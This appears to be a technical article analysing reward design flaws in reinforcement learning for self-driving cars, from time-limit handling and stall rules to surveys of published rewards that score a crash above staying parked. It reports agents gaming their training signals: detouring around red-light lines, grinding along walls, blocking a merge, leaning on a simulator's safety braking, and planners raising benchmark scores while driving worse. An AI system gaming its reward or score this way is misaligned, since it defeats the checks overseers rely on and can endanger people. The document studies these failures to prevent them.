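Treating the time limit as a termination makes the agent underestimate the penalty for letting time run out. At γ = 0.999, an agent that cannot see the clock misses two-thirds of the penalty. If the agent can see the clock, the effect is strongest near the end of the episode. Suppose a car is waiting at a junction with one second left and its destination is three seconds away. Pulling out carries a 10 per cent risk of a 20-point collision penalty, an average loss of 2 points. Under termination, waiting loses only 1 point, so the car should wait. If the limit is treated as a truncation instead, waiting loses 10 points or more, so the car should go.

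Under a living penalty, though, truncation makes the critic count penalties beyond step 500, so an early crash avoids more of them. At γ = 0.999, the collision penalty needed to make an early crash worse than parking rises from about 38 to almost 100, so correcting the code can make the agent crash early again.

With a survival bonus of 0.1 per step, the values in the table become positive, and treating the time limit as termination leaves out future rewards instead of future penalties. A car with one second left then seems to have only 1 point still to earn, so it loses little by crashing beyond the collision penalty. If the time limit is treated as truncation, a car that crashes also loses the 10 or 100 points it could have earned by driving on.

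### What the experiments found

Pardo and colleagues showed this with a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for hopping forward. When episodes lasted 300 steps and the robot could observe the time remaining, it learned to throw itself forward just before the limit to gain distance. This is the right policy for a 300-step episode, but the robot would fall if the run continued. When the program instead included the estimated value of future rewards at the limit, a robot trained in episodes of only 200 steps could hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

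The same robot also receives a bonus for staying upright. The ordinary agent, trained without discounting or information about the time, learned to stay in place and collect the bonus, much like a car that parks to collect a survival bonus.

In another experiment by Pardo and colleagues, an agent crossed a grid with a living penalty of 1 point per step and a limit of 200 steps. It learned from a buffer of past experience, as many driving agents do. When the program treated timeouts as terminations, performance fell quickly as the buffer grew. When the program kept the future value instead, the agent learned much faster and the size of the buffer hardly mattered. Pardo and colleagues explain that where timeouts occur changes with the agent's behaviour, so old records of them become misleading.

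The *Queue of Cars* task shows how a deadline can make a dangerous manoeuvre worthwhile. A vehicle sits in a slow queue, nine places from its exit, and earns 1 point only for getting there. At each step, it has a 50 per cent chance of moving forward if it stays in the queue and an 80 per cent chance if it overtakes, but overtaking also carries a 10 per cent risk of a collision that ends the episode. Without discounting or a time limit, a car that stays in the queue always arrives eventually, while one that always overtakes arrives only about 35 per cent of the time. A time limit makes overtaking the better choice when little time remains. Agents that could see the remaining time learned when to overtake, while the others learned various worse strategies. If the limit exists only to save computing time, the agent learns to take risks to meet a deadline that passengers don't have.

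Remonda, Krebs and colleagues (2021) made the most direct comparison in a driving task. In *Formula RL*, they trained racing agents in TORCS, an open-source racing simulator, with a reward based on speed along a reference line and deductions for straying from it. They did ten training runs with the step limit treated as a termination, then ten with it treated as a truncation. The truncation runs reached a higher maximum reward per episode.

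The comparison covers one algorithm on a simple, nearly oval track that a car can complete without braking. Remonda and colleagues report training rewards but no separate lap times for the two versions, so it is unclear how much faster the better agents drove. They call the change essential when episodes last only a few steps, as in training on single corners.

The averaging formula supports this. At γ = 0.99, a car that earns the same reward r at every step should have a value of 100r. Treating the time limit as termination lowers this to about 83r with a 500-step limit and to about 17r with a 20-step limit. In a drive through a single corner, termination also leaves out most of the benefit of exiting fast, because that benefit comes mainly on the following straight. Truncation can capture it only if the critic can reliably estimate what happens on the straight. Pardo and colleagues recommend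 starting episodes in varied enough places for the agent to gain the experience that such estimates need.

### Time limits in published driving research

Knox and colleagues rarely found out how the ten driving papers they examined most closely coded their time limits. They suspect that most of these limits existed only to make training feasible and that the programs handled them correctly. LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds, was an exception because it discarded every drive that reached its limit of 1,200 steps. A car that stood still throughout would have lost 120 points, but the critic was never trained on such drives. Knox and colleagues call the resulting value function "somewhat optimistic". If cars often got stuck in one place, the critic's estimate for that place would reflect only the drives that got away from it or crashed.

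Even a correctly coded time limit can change how much risk is worth taking if the limit is part of the task. One of the papers trains a car to cross junctions, with rewards of −0.01 per 0.2-second step, −10 for a collision and +1 for getting across. The limit is 20 seconds at open junctions and 60 seconds at junctions with a blocked view. Without discounting, waiting until the limit loses 1 point at an open junction and 3 points at a blocked one. If we ignore the time needed to cross, driving straight out scores higher than waiting when the collision risk is below 18 per cent at the open junction or 36 per cent at the blocked one. The longer limit therefore doubles the acceptable risk for the same collision penalty. At γ = 0.99, the thresholds are about 15 and 18 per cent, so discounting removes most of the difference.

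A designer can also subtract points when time runs out. Another system in the sample subtracts 50 for this, the same as for a collision, and allows enough time to cover the route at 10 km/h. This removes the gain from waiting until time runs out, but a car that can no longer arrive in time has little reason to avoid a crash. Driving in the wrong lane also ends the episode but subtracts only 1 point, so changing to the wrong lane just before the limit would save 49 points. An agent that can't observe how much time is left would find this hard to time, and there is no report that the system learned to do it.

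### Ending the drive of a stationary car

A rule against standing still can make standing still more attractive. In the earlier example with a living penalty of 0.1 and a collision penalty of 20, arriving returned −15, an early crash −22 and parking −50. If a new rule ends the episode after ten seconds without movement, parking returns −10, the highest of the three. With discounting at γ = 0.99, parking still returns more than arriving (−6.3 versus −8.4). An extra penalty of 6 when the rule ends the drive would make arriving the better choice with or without discounting.

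With a survival bonus of 0.1 per step, the same rule works as intended, because it cuts the return from parking from 50 to 10, while arriving still returns 35. But a car that creeps just above the rule's speed threshold still gets the full 50. At slightly over 1 km/h, it would need only about 14 metres of road for a 50-second episode.

Pardo and colleagues note that a learning program can still count estimated future rewards when an episode ends early for a reason that isn't part of the task. If the agent is penalized for each time step, treating a stall as this kind of ending, called a truncation, would keep it from escaping further penalties by standing still. It would also weaken the rule against standing still when the agent earns a bonus for each step it survives, because the critic would keep counting the future bonuses for staying parked.

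In *End-to-End Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Urban Driving using Implicit Affordances*, Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019) trained a CARLA agent without a destination or time limit. An episode ended with a 1-point penalty when the agent hit something, ran a red light, strayed more than 2 metres from the lane centre or was "stuck for no reason". Standing at a red light or behind an obstacle did not count as being stuck.

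The lost reward deters the agent much more than that single point. The agent earns up to 1 point per step for matching a desired speed, which is 40 km/h on an open road. Knox and colleagues report a γ of 0.99 for this agent, so good driving is worth up to 100 points. Creeping at 1 km/h avoids the stall rule but earns only 0.025 points per step, or 2.5 in total. A car that drives at 40 km/h for one second and then crashes earns more than that, so the agent has little reason to creep.

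The exceptions leave a larger gap, because the desired speed falls to zero near a red light or behind an obstacle, so a stationary car gets the full speed reward there. If the vehicle in front never moved, the car could stay behind it forever and earn as much as it could by driving perfectly. The rule gives better protection at traffic lights, where the exception ends when the light turns green. A car that then stayed put, as some of the Roach policies did, would risk ending its episode. In describing their main experiments, Toromanoff and colleagues mention no agent that crept or parked behind an obstacle.

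They also trained an agent with the desired speed fixed at 40 km/h, so that it could learn to brake only from how episodes ended. It ran about 70 per cent of red lights and hit almost 60 per cent of pedestrians, while one of the two best agents ran about 2 per cent of lights and hit about 18 per cent of pedestrians. Discounting may explain part of this. When the car stops for a 30-second wait at a red light, the 100 points of later driving are worth only about 5. Stopping still scores higher than running the light, but the margin is small and hard to learn from.

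The speed reward in Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), *From Imitation to Exploration*, leaves a similar gap. A car that stands still where it "should stop" gets the same speed reward as a car at top speed. If it is stuck for a long time, the penalties for leaving its route shrink, which is meant to encourage it to change lanes. This makes going around an obstacle cheaper, but the speed reward for staying is already at its maximum. (As printed, the formula takes the larger of the car's combined speed and distance reward and the maximum speed, which would give a car parked anywhere the full amount. Presumably the code takes the smaller.)

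*InDRiVE* (Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) uses a simpler rule that ends an episode in CARLA when the car stays below 1 km/h for a minute. The rule has no exceptions, but many ordinary waits are shorter than that. Episodes are limited to 100 seconds, so the rule shortens an episode by at most 40 seconds. It would not catch a car that crept at 2 km/h or rolled forward briefly once a minute.

The lane-following reward subtracts 0.26 points per step from a stationary car, mostly for missing the target speed of 5 m/s. The stall rule adds no penalty, so it reduces a parked car's total loss from 260 points to 156. But this reduction only begins a minute after the car stops, and at γ = 0.99 it is worth only about 0.06 points at the moment of stopping. The rule therefore barely changes the incentive to stop.

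Crossing a lane marking ends the episode immediately. The only penalty is for leaving the lane centre, at most 2 points per step. An agent that can't yet drive could therefore lose fewer points by doing this than by standing still, for which the discounted penalty is about 26 points. Khanzada and Kwon report no such behaviour. An agent they trained from scratch with this reward completed all its lane-following test drives in the town where it had trained, so by then it can't have been creeping or trying to end episodes early.

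They also list the time limit as a termination. Their agent learns a model of its surroundings that also predicts whether the episode will continue, so the model learns from the time limit that a drive can end without any visible cause. The effect is small with 1,000 steps per episode. If a car can't tell how much time has passed and earns the same reward at every step, the estimated value would be about 9 per cent too low.

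### Driving until someone intervenes

In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) relied almost entirely on ending the episode to teach safe driving. They trained a real two-seat electric car to follow its lane on a 250-metre stretch of private road. The reward was forward speed, and an episode ended when the safety driver took over or the car exceeded 10 km/h. Neither ending had a penalty, so the car lost only the reward it could have earned by driving on.

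This reward gives a car a little for driving 5 metres before an intervention and nothing for standing still. An untrained agent therefore gains nothing by parking, and because rewards are never negative, it gains nothing by ending the episode early. Treating interventions as terminations backfired in the emergency-stop experiment, but the task Kendall and colleagues set was to drive forward without interventions.

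"Learning to Drive in a Day" describes the value of a state as the average distance travelled before an infraction, which is true only if future rewards aren't discounted. The system was trained with γ = 0.9 and ran at ten steps a second, so the weights of all future rewards add up to one second of driving. At 10 km/h, the value can't exceed the equivalent of 2.8 metres, whether the car is going to drive another 50 metres or 5 kilometres. An intervention one second away lowers the value by 35 per cent, and an intervention five seconds away lowers it by half a per cent. The value function therefore mainly measures the car's speed and whether the safety driver is about to take over.

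This is enough for following a lane, where mistakes have consequences within a few seconds. Discounting also encourages the car to keep up its speed. Without discounting or a time limit, crawling along the road would earn as much as driving it at 10 km/h, with less risk of an intervention. With γ = 0.9, halving the speed halves the value. However, even the most dangerous mistake reduces the agent's return by no more than the equivalent of 2.8 metres of driving, so the method depends on a safety driver who intervenes in time.

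When the driver had to take over for reasons unrelated to the car's driving, such as another vehicle needing the road, Kendall and colleagues deleted the episode and restored the networks to their earlier state. LeTS-Drive discarded drives based on how long the car took, which depends on the policy. Deleting drives interrupted by other traffic should therefore cause less bias.

Their best agent drove the whole 250 metres without an intervention after 11 training episodes and about 15 minutes. It was tested on the same road where it trained. A car that drove straight at a constant speed needed 11 interventions over the same distance. Kendall and colleagues warn that an agent with this reward may avoid difficult manoeuvres, such as turning right in Britain, because the reward does not depend on reaching a destination. They also expect learning to slow as the car improves, since the safety driver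 will intervene less often and interventions are the agent's only sign of a mistake.

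## What other loopholes have driving agents exploited?

Kendall and colleagues had a safety driver to judge whether the car was driving properly. In a simulator, a program does this job, and it can detect only what someone has coded it to detect. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising machine behaviour and separates systems that game their training signal from systems that break the intended limits of their environment. In driving, the two categories overlap, because the simulator's lines, walls and physics determine what the reward can penalise.

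### Driving round a red light

In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, researchers at the University of Tartu trained a policy by self-play, with copies of it driving all the moving cars. They used a map of Tartu with 436 kilometres of lanes, and each episode placed 32 agents in a 200-metre-wide square for 20 to 40 seconds. The model they studied more closely trained for more than a week on one graphics processor and gathered 57 years of driving experience.

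The map represented each traffic light as a coloured line across the lane entering the junction. A car lost up to 1 point if its outline touched the line while the light was red. But the line didn't extend across the oncoming lane, so the policy learned to swing into that lane, pass the end of the line and enter the junction without a penalty.

The other reward terms did little to prevent it. In the tests, an agent lost a full point for crossing a red line, as much as it earned for reaching four waypoints. Waypoints were about five seconds apart and a red light lasted at most ten seconds, so waiting delayed the car by at most two waypoints, worth 0.5 points. If the program measured a car's angle from the lane it was in, an agent taking a detour could also lose up to 0.5 points at the test settings for facing the wrong way for two seconds. But the researchers varied the weights between agents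 in training, and half of the agents would lose at most 0.05 points for the same two seconds.

The agents had little other reason to stop at a red light. The lights were off in half the training episodes and changed at random times in the rest, so red did not reliably mean that other traffic was about to cross.

The researchers found the detour by inspecting 110 of the model's red-light violations in CARLA. They attributed 16 per cent of them, about 18 cases, to reward hacking. In the other 84 per cent or so, the light turned red after the car had crossed the line. The training program allowed this, but CARLA counts a violation if the car hasn't fully entered the junction when the light changes.

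The 16 per cent figure is uncertain because it comes from hand inspection. Even if the 110 cases were a random sample, the true share could plausibly lie between 11 and 24 per cent. It is also a share of violations, so it doesn't measure how often the car waited properly at red lights. The recordings don't show why the car swerved, and since this policy also used the oncoming lane to overtake, some apparent detours could have been attempts to pass a queue. Retraining with lines across the whole road would show which explanation is right.

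Gigaflow, the larger self-play system that the Tartu team set out to follow, had almost no red-light violations on the same CARLA routes. As far as the team could tell, Gigaflow modelled traffic lights and their penalties in much the same way. If so, the gap in the line and the mismatch with CARLA should have affected it too, so some other difference in the maps, models or training must matter.

The team suggests an extra penalty for driving through a junction while the light is red. This would remove the benefit of the detour, but the code would need to exempt cars that entered legally, or it would penalise them for clearing the junction.

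The policy also ran stop signs, but this didn't involve a loophole because its reward contained no rule about stopping. The map stored stop signs and give-way signs as the same kind of line, and the researchers chose not to penalise crossing it because most such lines in Tartu mean "give way". In 62 per cent of the 117 violations they watched, the car had no other vehicle to deal with. In 14 per cent, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

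### Missing friction and useful walls

In the Tartu team's early experiments, agents took sharp bends at speeds that no real car could manage. The simulator didn't limit tyre grip, so the agents had no reason to slow down. The researchers then capped each car's acceleration at μg, where g is gravity and μ is a friction coefficient drawn at random between 0.7 and 1.3. On a bend with a radius of 10 metres, a car now runs wide if it exceeds a limit of between 8.3 and 11.3 m/s, depending on μ.

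Racing games model tyres well, but hitting a wall may do a car much less harm than it would in reality. In *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, policies rewarded only for progress did not brake for sharp curves and ground along the walls instead. The researchers attribute this to discounting, which gives too little weight to the speed a car loses by hitting a wall. When they added a fixed penalty for wall contact, the agent either ignored it or braked fully and stood still to avoid touching anything, depending on the size of the penalty.

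A penalty proportional to the square of the car's speed solved the problem. A calculation suggests why this works better. Suppose a car earns 1 point per metre, and consider what it earns in a second of sliding along a wall.

| Penalty per second of contact | At 10 m/s | At 40 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 40 |
| Fixed, 20 points | −10 | 20 |
| 0.05 × speed squared | 5 | −40 |

With the fixed penalty, a fast car still gains from using the wall, while a slow beginner loses points and may learn to stop. The squared penalty is small for the beginner's slow collisions and large for fast ones.

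Later Gran Turismo agents have a similar safeguard. Vasco and colleagues penalize the agent by the time it spends touching a wall multiplied by the car's speed, which equals the distance driven in contact with the wall. They explain that the penalty stops the agent from using walls to change direction quickly. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (2025) uses the same formula and gives the same reason.

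Both agents also lose reward for cutting corners. Rewarding progress along the centre line encourages this. A straight line across a right-angled bend with a 50-metre radius is 71 metres long, but it earns the car 79 metres of progress. Vasco and colleagues count a car as off the course when at least three tyres are outside the track limits, so it can put two over the line without penalty. According to *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), the reward for GT Sophy, an earlier racing agent, penalises the time that any one tyre spends off the course.

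These penalties are weaker evidence of agents exploiting a loophole than the wall-grinding in Gran Turismo Sport, because anyone who knows the rules of racing would penalize corner cutting whether or not an agent had tried it.

### Holding up the merge

A reward can also go wrong by averaging over the wrong thing. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) used Flow to simulate cars joining a motorway from a slip road. A learned policy controlled the acceleration of some of the merging cars, and a standard model of human driving controlled the rest. The true objective was to keep journey times and accelerations low, but the researchers deliberately trained the policy on a reward that used average speed instead of journey time.

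Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the motorway traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped the automated cars on the slip road. This raised the average speed, because the many cars on the motorway no longer had to make room, but it also raised the average journey time, because the automated cars were stuck.

Suppose the reward is the average speed of all cars, with 20 on the motorway and 2 waiting to join. If merging slows everyone to 24 m/s, the average is 24 m/s. If the two cars stay put and the traffic flows at 27 m/s, the average is 20 × 27/22, or about 24.5 m/s, so blocking the merge scores higher. With this many cars, blocking scores higher whenever merging would slow the traffic by more than about 9 per cent. The two stationary cars lower the average speed by the same amount however long they wait, whereas every extra second they wait adds to the average journey time.

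Pan and colleagues varied the size of the networks by a factor of at least 100. As the networks grew, the policy switched abruptly from merging to blocking, which was hard to predict from the smaller networks' results. In the traffic simulation, they also kept the network size fixed and let the policy choose its acceleration more finely. The training reward stayed about the same, but the true reward fell.

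Three of the four flawed traffic rewards that the researchers tested produced policies with a low true reward, but the one that gave too little weight to acceleration did not. The merging case was extreme because it was the only one in which the training reward and the true reward were negatively correlated. The experiment is good evidence that a more capable agent can find a loophole that a weaker one misses, but the researchers built the flaws themselves, so we can't use it to estimate how common such flaws are in practice.

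Standing still also inflated a score in *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026), a paper on simulated traffic whose driving style users can control. The researchers tested speed control by measuring how much an instruction changed the reward for speed. An early version of the model scored well because most of the vehicles given an instruction stalled. The researchers now read the score together with the share of vehicles that stall, the vehicles' speed relative to recorded traffic and how often they leave the road.

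### Letting the simulator brake

Before the ring-road agent in *Reward Redesign* learned to crash early, it commanded an acceleration of about 1.5 m/s² almost all the time and relied on SUMO's safety layer to brake and prevent collisions.

The developer recorded both the commanded and the actual speed in a test of 4,872 steps, about eight minutes of driving. SUMO had overridden 4,829 commands, or 99.1 per cent. Most of the corrections were small, averaging 0.17 m/s, though the largest was 13 m/s. A command to accelerate at 1.5 m/s² adds 0.15 m/s in a step of 0.1 seconds, so a typical override held the car at roughly its current speed.

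SUMO's one-sided corrections explain the policy. SUMO overrides the agent when it accelerates at the wrong time, so traffic keeps flowing, but it carries out unnecessary braking, which makes the car fall behind and lowers the reward. Always accelerating is therefore the safer choice. The developer reports that three learning algorithms (Q-learning, DQN and PPO) all learned some version of this policy and concludes that the environment caused it. That conclusion is reasonable, although the page gives override counts for only one test.

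The comparison of commanded and actual speeds showed that SUMO, not the agent, controlled the braking, although the policy looks acceptable from the traffic alone.

The developer's non-negative reward should help against early crashes, but it is unlikely to stop the agent from constantly accelerating. With the safety layer on, every drive lasts equally long, so the new reward ranks policies in the same order as the old one. If constant acceleration scored highest before, it still does. The reward includes a penalty for acceleration, but even if this applies to the commanded acceleration, a command of 1.5 m/s² subtracts only about 0.002 points per step, compared with a typical total loss of 0.5.

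### Scoring well on a benchmark

Benchmark scoring formulas can have loopholes, just as training rewards can. In CARLA's Leaderboard 2.0, every infraction multiplied the route-completion percentage by a factor below 1. According to *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026), agents could benefit from stopping early, before they collected more penalties. Leaderboard 2.1 instead divides that percentage by 1 plus a weighted count of infractions.

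Suppose a car commits one infraction per kilometre on a 10-kilometre route, and a single infraction reduces the score by 30 per cent under either formula.

| Distance driven before stopping | Leaderboard 2.0 | Leaderboard 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| 2.8 km | 10.3 | 12.7 |
| 10 km | 2.8 | 18.9 |

An agent gets the highest score under the old formula by giving up after 2.8 kilometres, whereas driving further always raises the score under the new formula, though by smaller and smaller amounts.

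*Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024) reports that ending drives early significantly affected scores without improving the driving, and proposes a normalised score that removes the incentive. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) uses that score for long routes. The agents in the 2024 paper had learned by imitation, so no reward had taught them to stop early, and the incentive to do so was for the people entering the benchmark.

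Newer planners train directly on a benchmark's score. In NAVSIM, a planner produces a four-second path for a recorded traffic scene. A simulated controller follows the path while the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. The score is zero if the car leaves the road or causes a collision with another road user, and otherwise depends mainly on progress, safe distances and comfort. It gives no weight to driving in the right direction. In *When the Score Becomes the Target*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) built 42 pairs of paths that differed in direction but matched in the scored respects. The wrong-way paths averaged 8.8 metres against traffic, yet the scores differed by only about 0.00002 on a scale from 0 to 1.

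They then compared planners before and after reinforcement learning. In the table, jitter is the total variation in how sharply the planned path turns, measured in radians.

| Planner | Score | Correct direction | Lane keeping | Jitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.980 → 0.967 | 0.860 → 0.802 | 0.50 → 1.69 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.879 → 0.905 | 0.987 → 0.985 | 0.863 → 0.851 | 0.48 → 0.55 |
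| DiffusionDrive, v1 → v2 | 0.881 → 0.909 | 0.981 → 0.968 | 0.860 → 0.840 | 0.62 → 1.99 |
| NoRD | 0.738 → 0.846 | 0.946 → 0.963 | 0.813 → 0.827 | 0.99 → 0.78 |

The first three planners raised their scores but got worse at things the score doesn't measure. The drop in direction compliance is small, though, and for Qwen-Drive it is within the noise. NoRD improved on every measure shown, so training on a flawed score doesn't always cause such declines. However, NoRD started from a much lower score and had more ordinary mistakes to correct.

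"Exploit" may be too strong a word for the jitter in DiffusionDrive v2's planned paths. When Zhu, Qu and colleagues smoothed the paths, they removed 70 to 74 per cent of the jitter and the average score changed by less than 0.01, so the planner had gained almost nothing from it. As with the weaving cars whose rewards ignored steering, training gave the planner no incentive to remove the jitter.

The simulated controller hides much of it, much as SUMO hid the ring-road agent's bad commands. To see how much the planners depended on the controller, the researchers ran 288 difficult scenes in which the planner chose a new path every half-second. Reinforcement learning raised ReCogDrive-2B's score by 0.218 with the controller in place but lowered it by 0.236 when the car followed each planned path exactly. Qwen-Drive's score rose by 0.136 with the controller but fell by 0.388 without it, as road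 departures increased from 26 before reinforcement learning to 111 after it. NoRD's score rose in both conditions.

The reversal arose as the planner revised its plans, not from the controller's smoothing of a single path. When the researchers froze Qwen-Drive's first plan, removing the controller changed the score by only 0.005. In an earlier set of runs without the controller, 83 per cent of its plans called for slowing down, but each new plan raised the speed for the same moment by an average of 2.2 m/s, so the planner kept postponing the braking. Real cars also use controllers to follow a planned path, so the test without one is not necessarily more realistic, but it does show that the gain came from the planner and controller together.

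A bug in the scoring software can distort results more than a gap in the scoring formula. Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation*, tested a program that drives straight ahead and receives no information about other vehicles. On more than 12,000 NAVSIM scenes, it scored 79.6 out of 100, while a replay of the human drivers scored 74.0. NAVSIM version 2.2 does not penalise a planner for failing a check that the human driver also failed. With certain versions of the underlying software, a numerical error sent both the planner's and the human's simulated cars kilometres off the road, so NAVSIM penalised almost nothing. When Wei and colleagues bypassed the faulty calculation, the human replay scored 88.9 and the straight-driving program 13.3.

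The blind program followed fixed rules, so no agent had learned to exploit this error. But a planner trained on the faulty score would have received almost no penalty for leaving the road or driving the wrong way.

Some developers now look for loopholes before training. Waymo's rater feedback score compares a planned path with up to three paths that human raters have judged, but it checks the car's position only at three and five seconds and counts only the best match. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a planner could wander between the two checkpoints or learn to aim for whichever highly rated path is easiest to match. The researchers therefore trained their planner with a check at every second and a weighted average over the raters' paths. Its standard score on unseen scenes rose from 7.68 to 8.21, but that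 score can't detect wandering between the checkpoints, so the improvement doesn't show whether the extra checks were needed.

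## How many published driving rewards prefer a crash to staying parked?

Knox and colleagues could test nine published rewards, and seven of them give a higher score to a drive that ends in a crash than to a car that never leaves its parking space. Their survey first appeared in 2021, with a journal version in 2023. They looked for faults in the formulas themselves, as Lu, Huang and colleagues did with Waymo's score, so they didn't need to train an agent.

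"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" reviews 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. Thirteen were all the papers found in leading robotics and machine-learning venues when the review began, and six came from venues closer to autonomous driving. The review examines ten of the papers closely, a selection it describes as arbitrary, and the reviewers wrote to the papers' authors for missing details. Only one of the ten had published its complete reward, discount factor, termination rules and time step, so an outsider could not have repeated the calculation for the others from the papers alone. The review then excluded one of the ten because its task appears to make collisions impossible.

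### The two drives

Knox and colleagues compare a car that drives without problems until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. They presume that any reasonable group of people affected would prefer the car to stay parked, so a reward that gives the crash a higher return ranks the two in the wrong order.

Each return is the sum of the rewards, without discounting. The calculations assume that, before the crash, the car incurs no avoidable penalties and drives at a speed that suits the reward or matches the paper's own results. They use a route length of one kilometre if the actual length can't be found. The parked car normally waits until the time limit.

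Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka's *Model-free Deep Reinforcement Learning for Urban Autonomous Driving* (2019) trains a car to get through a roundabout in CARLA. At each 0.1-second step, the car earns one point per m/s of speed, up to 5 points, and loses 0.1 points. It also loses 10 points for a collision and 1 for leaving its lane. Knox and colleagues assume a 125-metre route, which takes 25 seconds at 5 m/s, or half the time limit.

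| | Crash halfway | Park | Arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed reward | 625 | 0 | 1,250 |
| Living penalty | −12.5 | −50 | −25 |
| Collision and leaving the lane | −11 | 0 | 0 |
| Return | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |

The crash earns over 650 points more than staying parked. The collision penalty is 10, and it would have to exceed 661 for parking to score higher.

*Navigating Occluded Intersections with Autonomous Vehicles using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Isele, Rahimi and colleagues, 2018) uses the junction reward with the time limits described earlier. It takes off 10 points for a collision and gives 1 point for getting across, with no reward for speed or distance. Knox and colleagues assume that crossing takes 4 seconds. A crash after 2 seconds then returns −10.1, waiting out the 20-second limit returns −1, and crossing returns 0.8. The reward passes the test because waiting returns more than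 crashing. It would also pass with the 60-second limit, under which waiting returns −3.

### The nine results

Four of the other rewards come from papers not yet named. *CARLA* (Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2017) introduced the simulator, and *CIRL* (Liang and colleagues, 2018) combined imitation with reinforcement learning. *Deep Distributional Reinforcement Learning Based High-Level Driving Policy Determination* (Min, Kim and Huh, 2019) trained a motorway agent. *Learning Hierarchical Behavior and Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Wang and colleagues, 2020) trained an agent to choose manoeuvres for a separate motion planner. The last three rewards come from Jaritz and colleagues, Toromanoff and colleagues, and LeTS-Drive.

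The right-hand column of the table gives the points lost in the crash divided by the points earned per metre of good driving, calculated from the same figures.

| Reward | Crash halfway | Park | Arrive | Metres of driving that make up for the crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 | 1.1 |
| Dosovitskiy and colleagues | 501 | 0 | 1,003 | 2 |
| Jaritz and colleagues | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 | 0 |
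| Liang and colleagues | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 | 31 |
| Min and colleagues | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 | 7 |
| Wang and colleagues | 174.8 | −3,711.2 | 549.6 | 111 |
| Toromanoff and colleagues | 599 | 25 | 1,200 | 0.8 |
| Isele and colleagues | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 | no reward per metre |
| LeTS-Drive | −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 | no reward per metre |

The crash figure for LeTS-Drive is a correction. Knox and colleagues print −515.71, in the journal as well as in the earlier version, but that is the result for a car that hits something at zero speed. They say they assume the average speed of 1.35 m/s, and the penalty of 1,000 × (speed² + 0.5) then comes to about 2,326 points. With the small penalties before the crash, the return is −2,342, which also fits the break-even figure they print for this reward. LeTS-Drive passes the test either way. (The arrival figure for Min and colleagues is about 10 points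 too low, apparently because the sum includes a collision penalty. This doesn't affect the order either.)

All seven rewards that fail the test give the car points while it drives, mostly for speed or distance, whereas the two that pass give it nothing before it arrives. Under those seven, a car that crashes halfway along a route usually scores higher than a parked one because of the points it earned before the crash. Only two of the seven, from Chen and colleagues and Wang and colleagues, make a parked car lose points, so they are the only ones under which a car can also gain by crashing to end the penalties early.

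The roundabout reward has both faults. A car that crashed at the start, before earning anything, would lose about 11 points, while a parked car loses 50. Discounting doesn't remove the incentive to crash, because the program discounts once per decision, every 0.4 seconds, which leaves the parked car's penalties worth about 29 points. Discounting at every 0.1-second step would reduce them to about 10, slightly less than the crash loses.

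### How far the count depends on the assumptions

Knox and colleagues invite readers to try other assumptions and expect the qualitative results to hold, which they mostly do. The route length of one kilometre is a guess for five of the seven failing rewards, but all five would still fail on any route longer than about 60 metres. Applying the discount factor that each team used with its reward also leaves all nine comparisons unchanged.

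Wang and colleagues' reward is less clear-cut. It subtracts the difference between the car's actual and desired speeds. Knox and colleagues fix the desired speed at 60 km/h, but the agent sets it by choosing to speed up or slow down. If it kept choosing to slow down, the desired speed would approach zero and the penalty for standing still would almost disappear. The reward also gives 7.5 points a second when no other vehicle is near, so the parked car would collect about 2,290 points by the time limit. Parking would then score higher than crashing, but also higher than arriving, which returns only 550 points.

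Two of the other failures have little bearing on road safety. Jaritz and colleagues trained their agent for a racing game, and Knox and colleagues say that real-world standards shouldn't apply to it. Min and colleagues' car can't drive slower than 40 km/h, so it can't park. For that reward, staying parked means that the owner decides not to send the car out.

Nine rewards are also too few for a precise estimate. Even if they were a random sample, the true share of published driving rewards that fail could be anywhere from about 40 to 97 per cent. Knox and colleagues didn't calculate returns for the nine papers outside their close study, but from reading those rewards they suspect a similar proportion would fail.

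### What the wrong order means for a trained agent

Arriving has the highest return of the three drives under all nine rewards. A reward that scores a crash above staying parked therefore tolerates crashes, but an agent trained with it will not necessarily seek them. Halfway through the roundabout, Chen and colleagues' car can still earn another 612.5 points by driving on. If it crashes there, it loses those points and a further 11 in penalties for the collision and leaving the lane.

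The future reward a car forfeits by crashing deters crashes far more than the penalty does, but it shrinks as the car nears its destination. The roundabout reward has no arrival bonus, so a car that crashes one metre before its destination still gets 98 per cent of the return it would have got by arriving.

The tolerance matters most when a little risk saves time. Suppose entering the roundabout now instead of a second later risks an immediate collision. Without discounting, waiting loses 1 point and a collision loses about 1,236, so the car should wait unless the risk is below 0.08 per cent. With the discounting that Chen and colleagues used, a second's delay lowers the value of the whole drive by about 24 points and a collision lowers it by about 925, so the car should accept a risk of up to 2.6 per cent, or one collision for every 39 seconds saved. Raising the collision penalty to 662,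 just enough to pass the test, would lower that limit only to 1.5 per cent.

Knox and colleagues have a finer check for rewards that pass. It finds the share p of drives that must succeed for driving to return as much, on average, as parking:

p = (parking − crash) / (arrival − crash)

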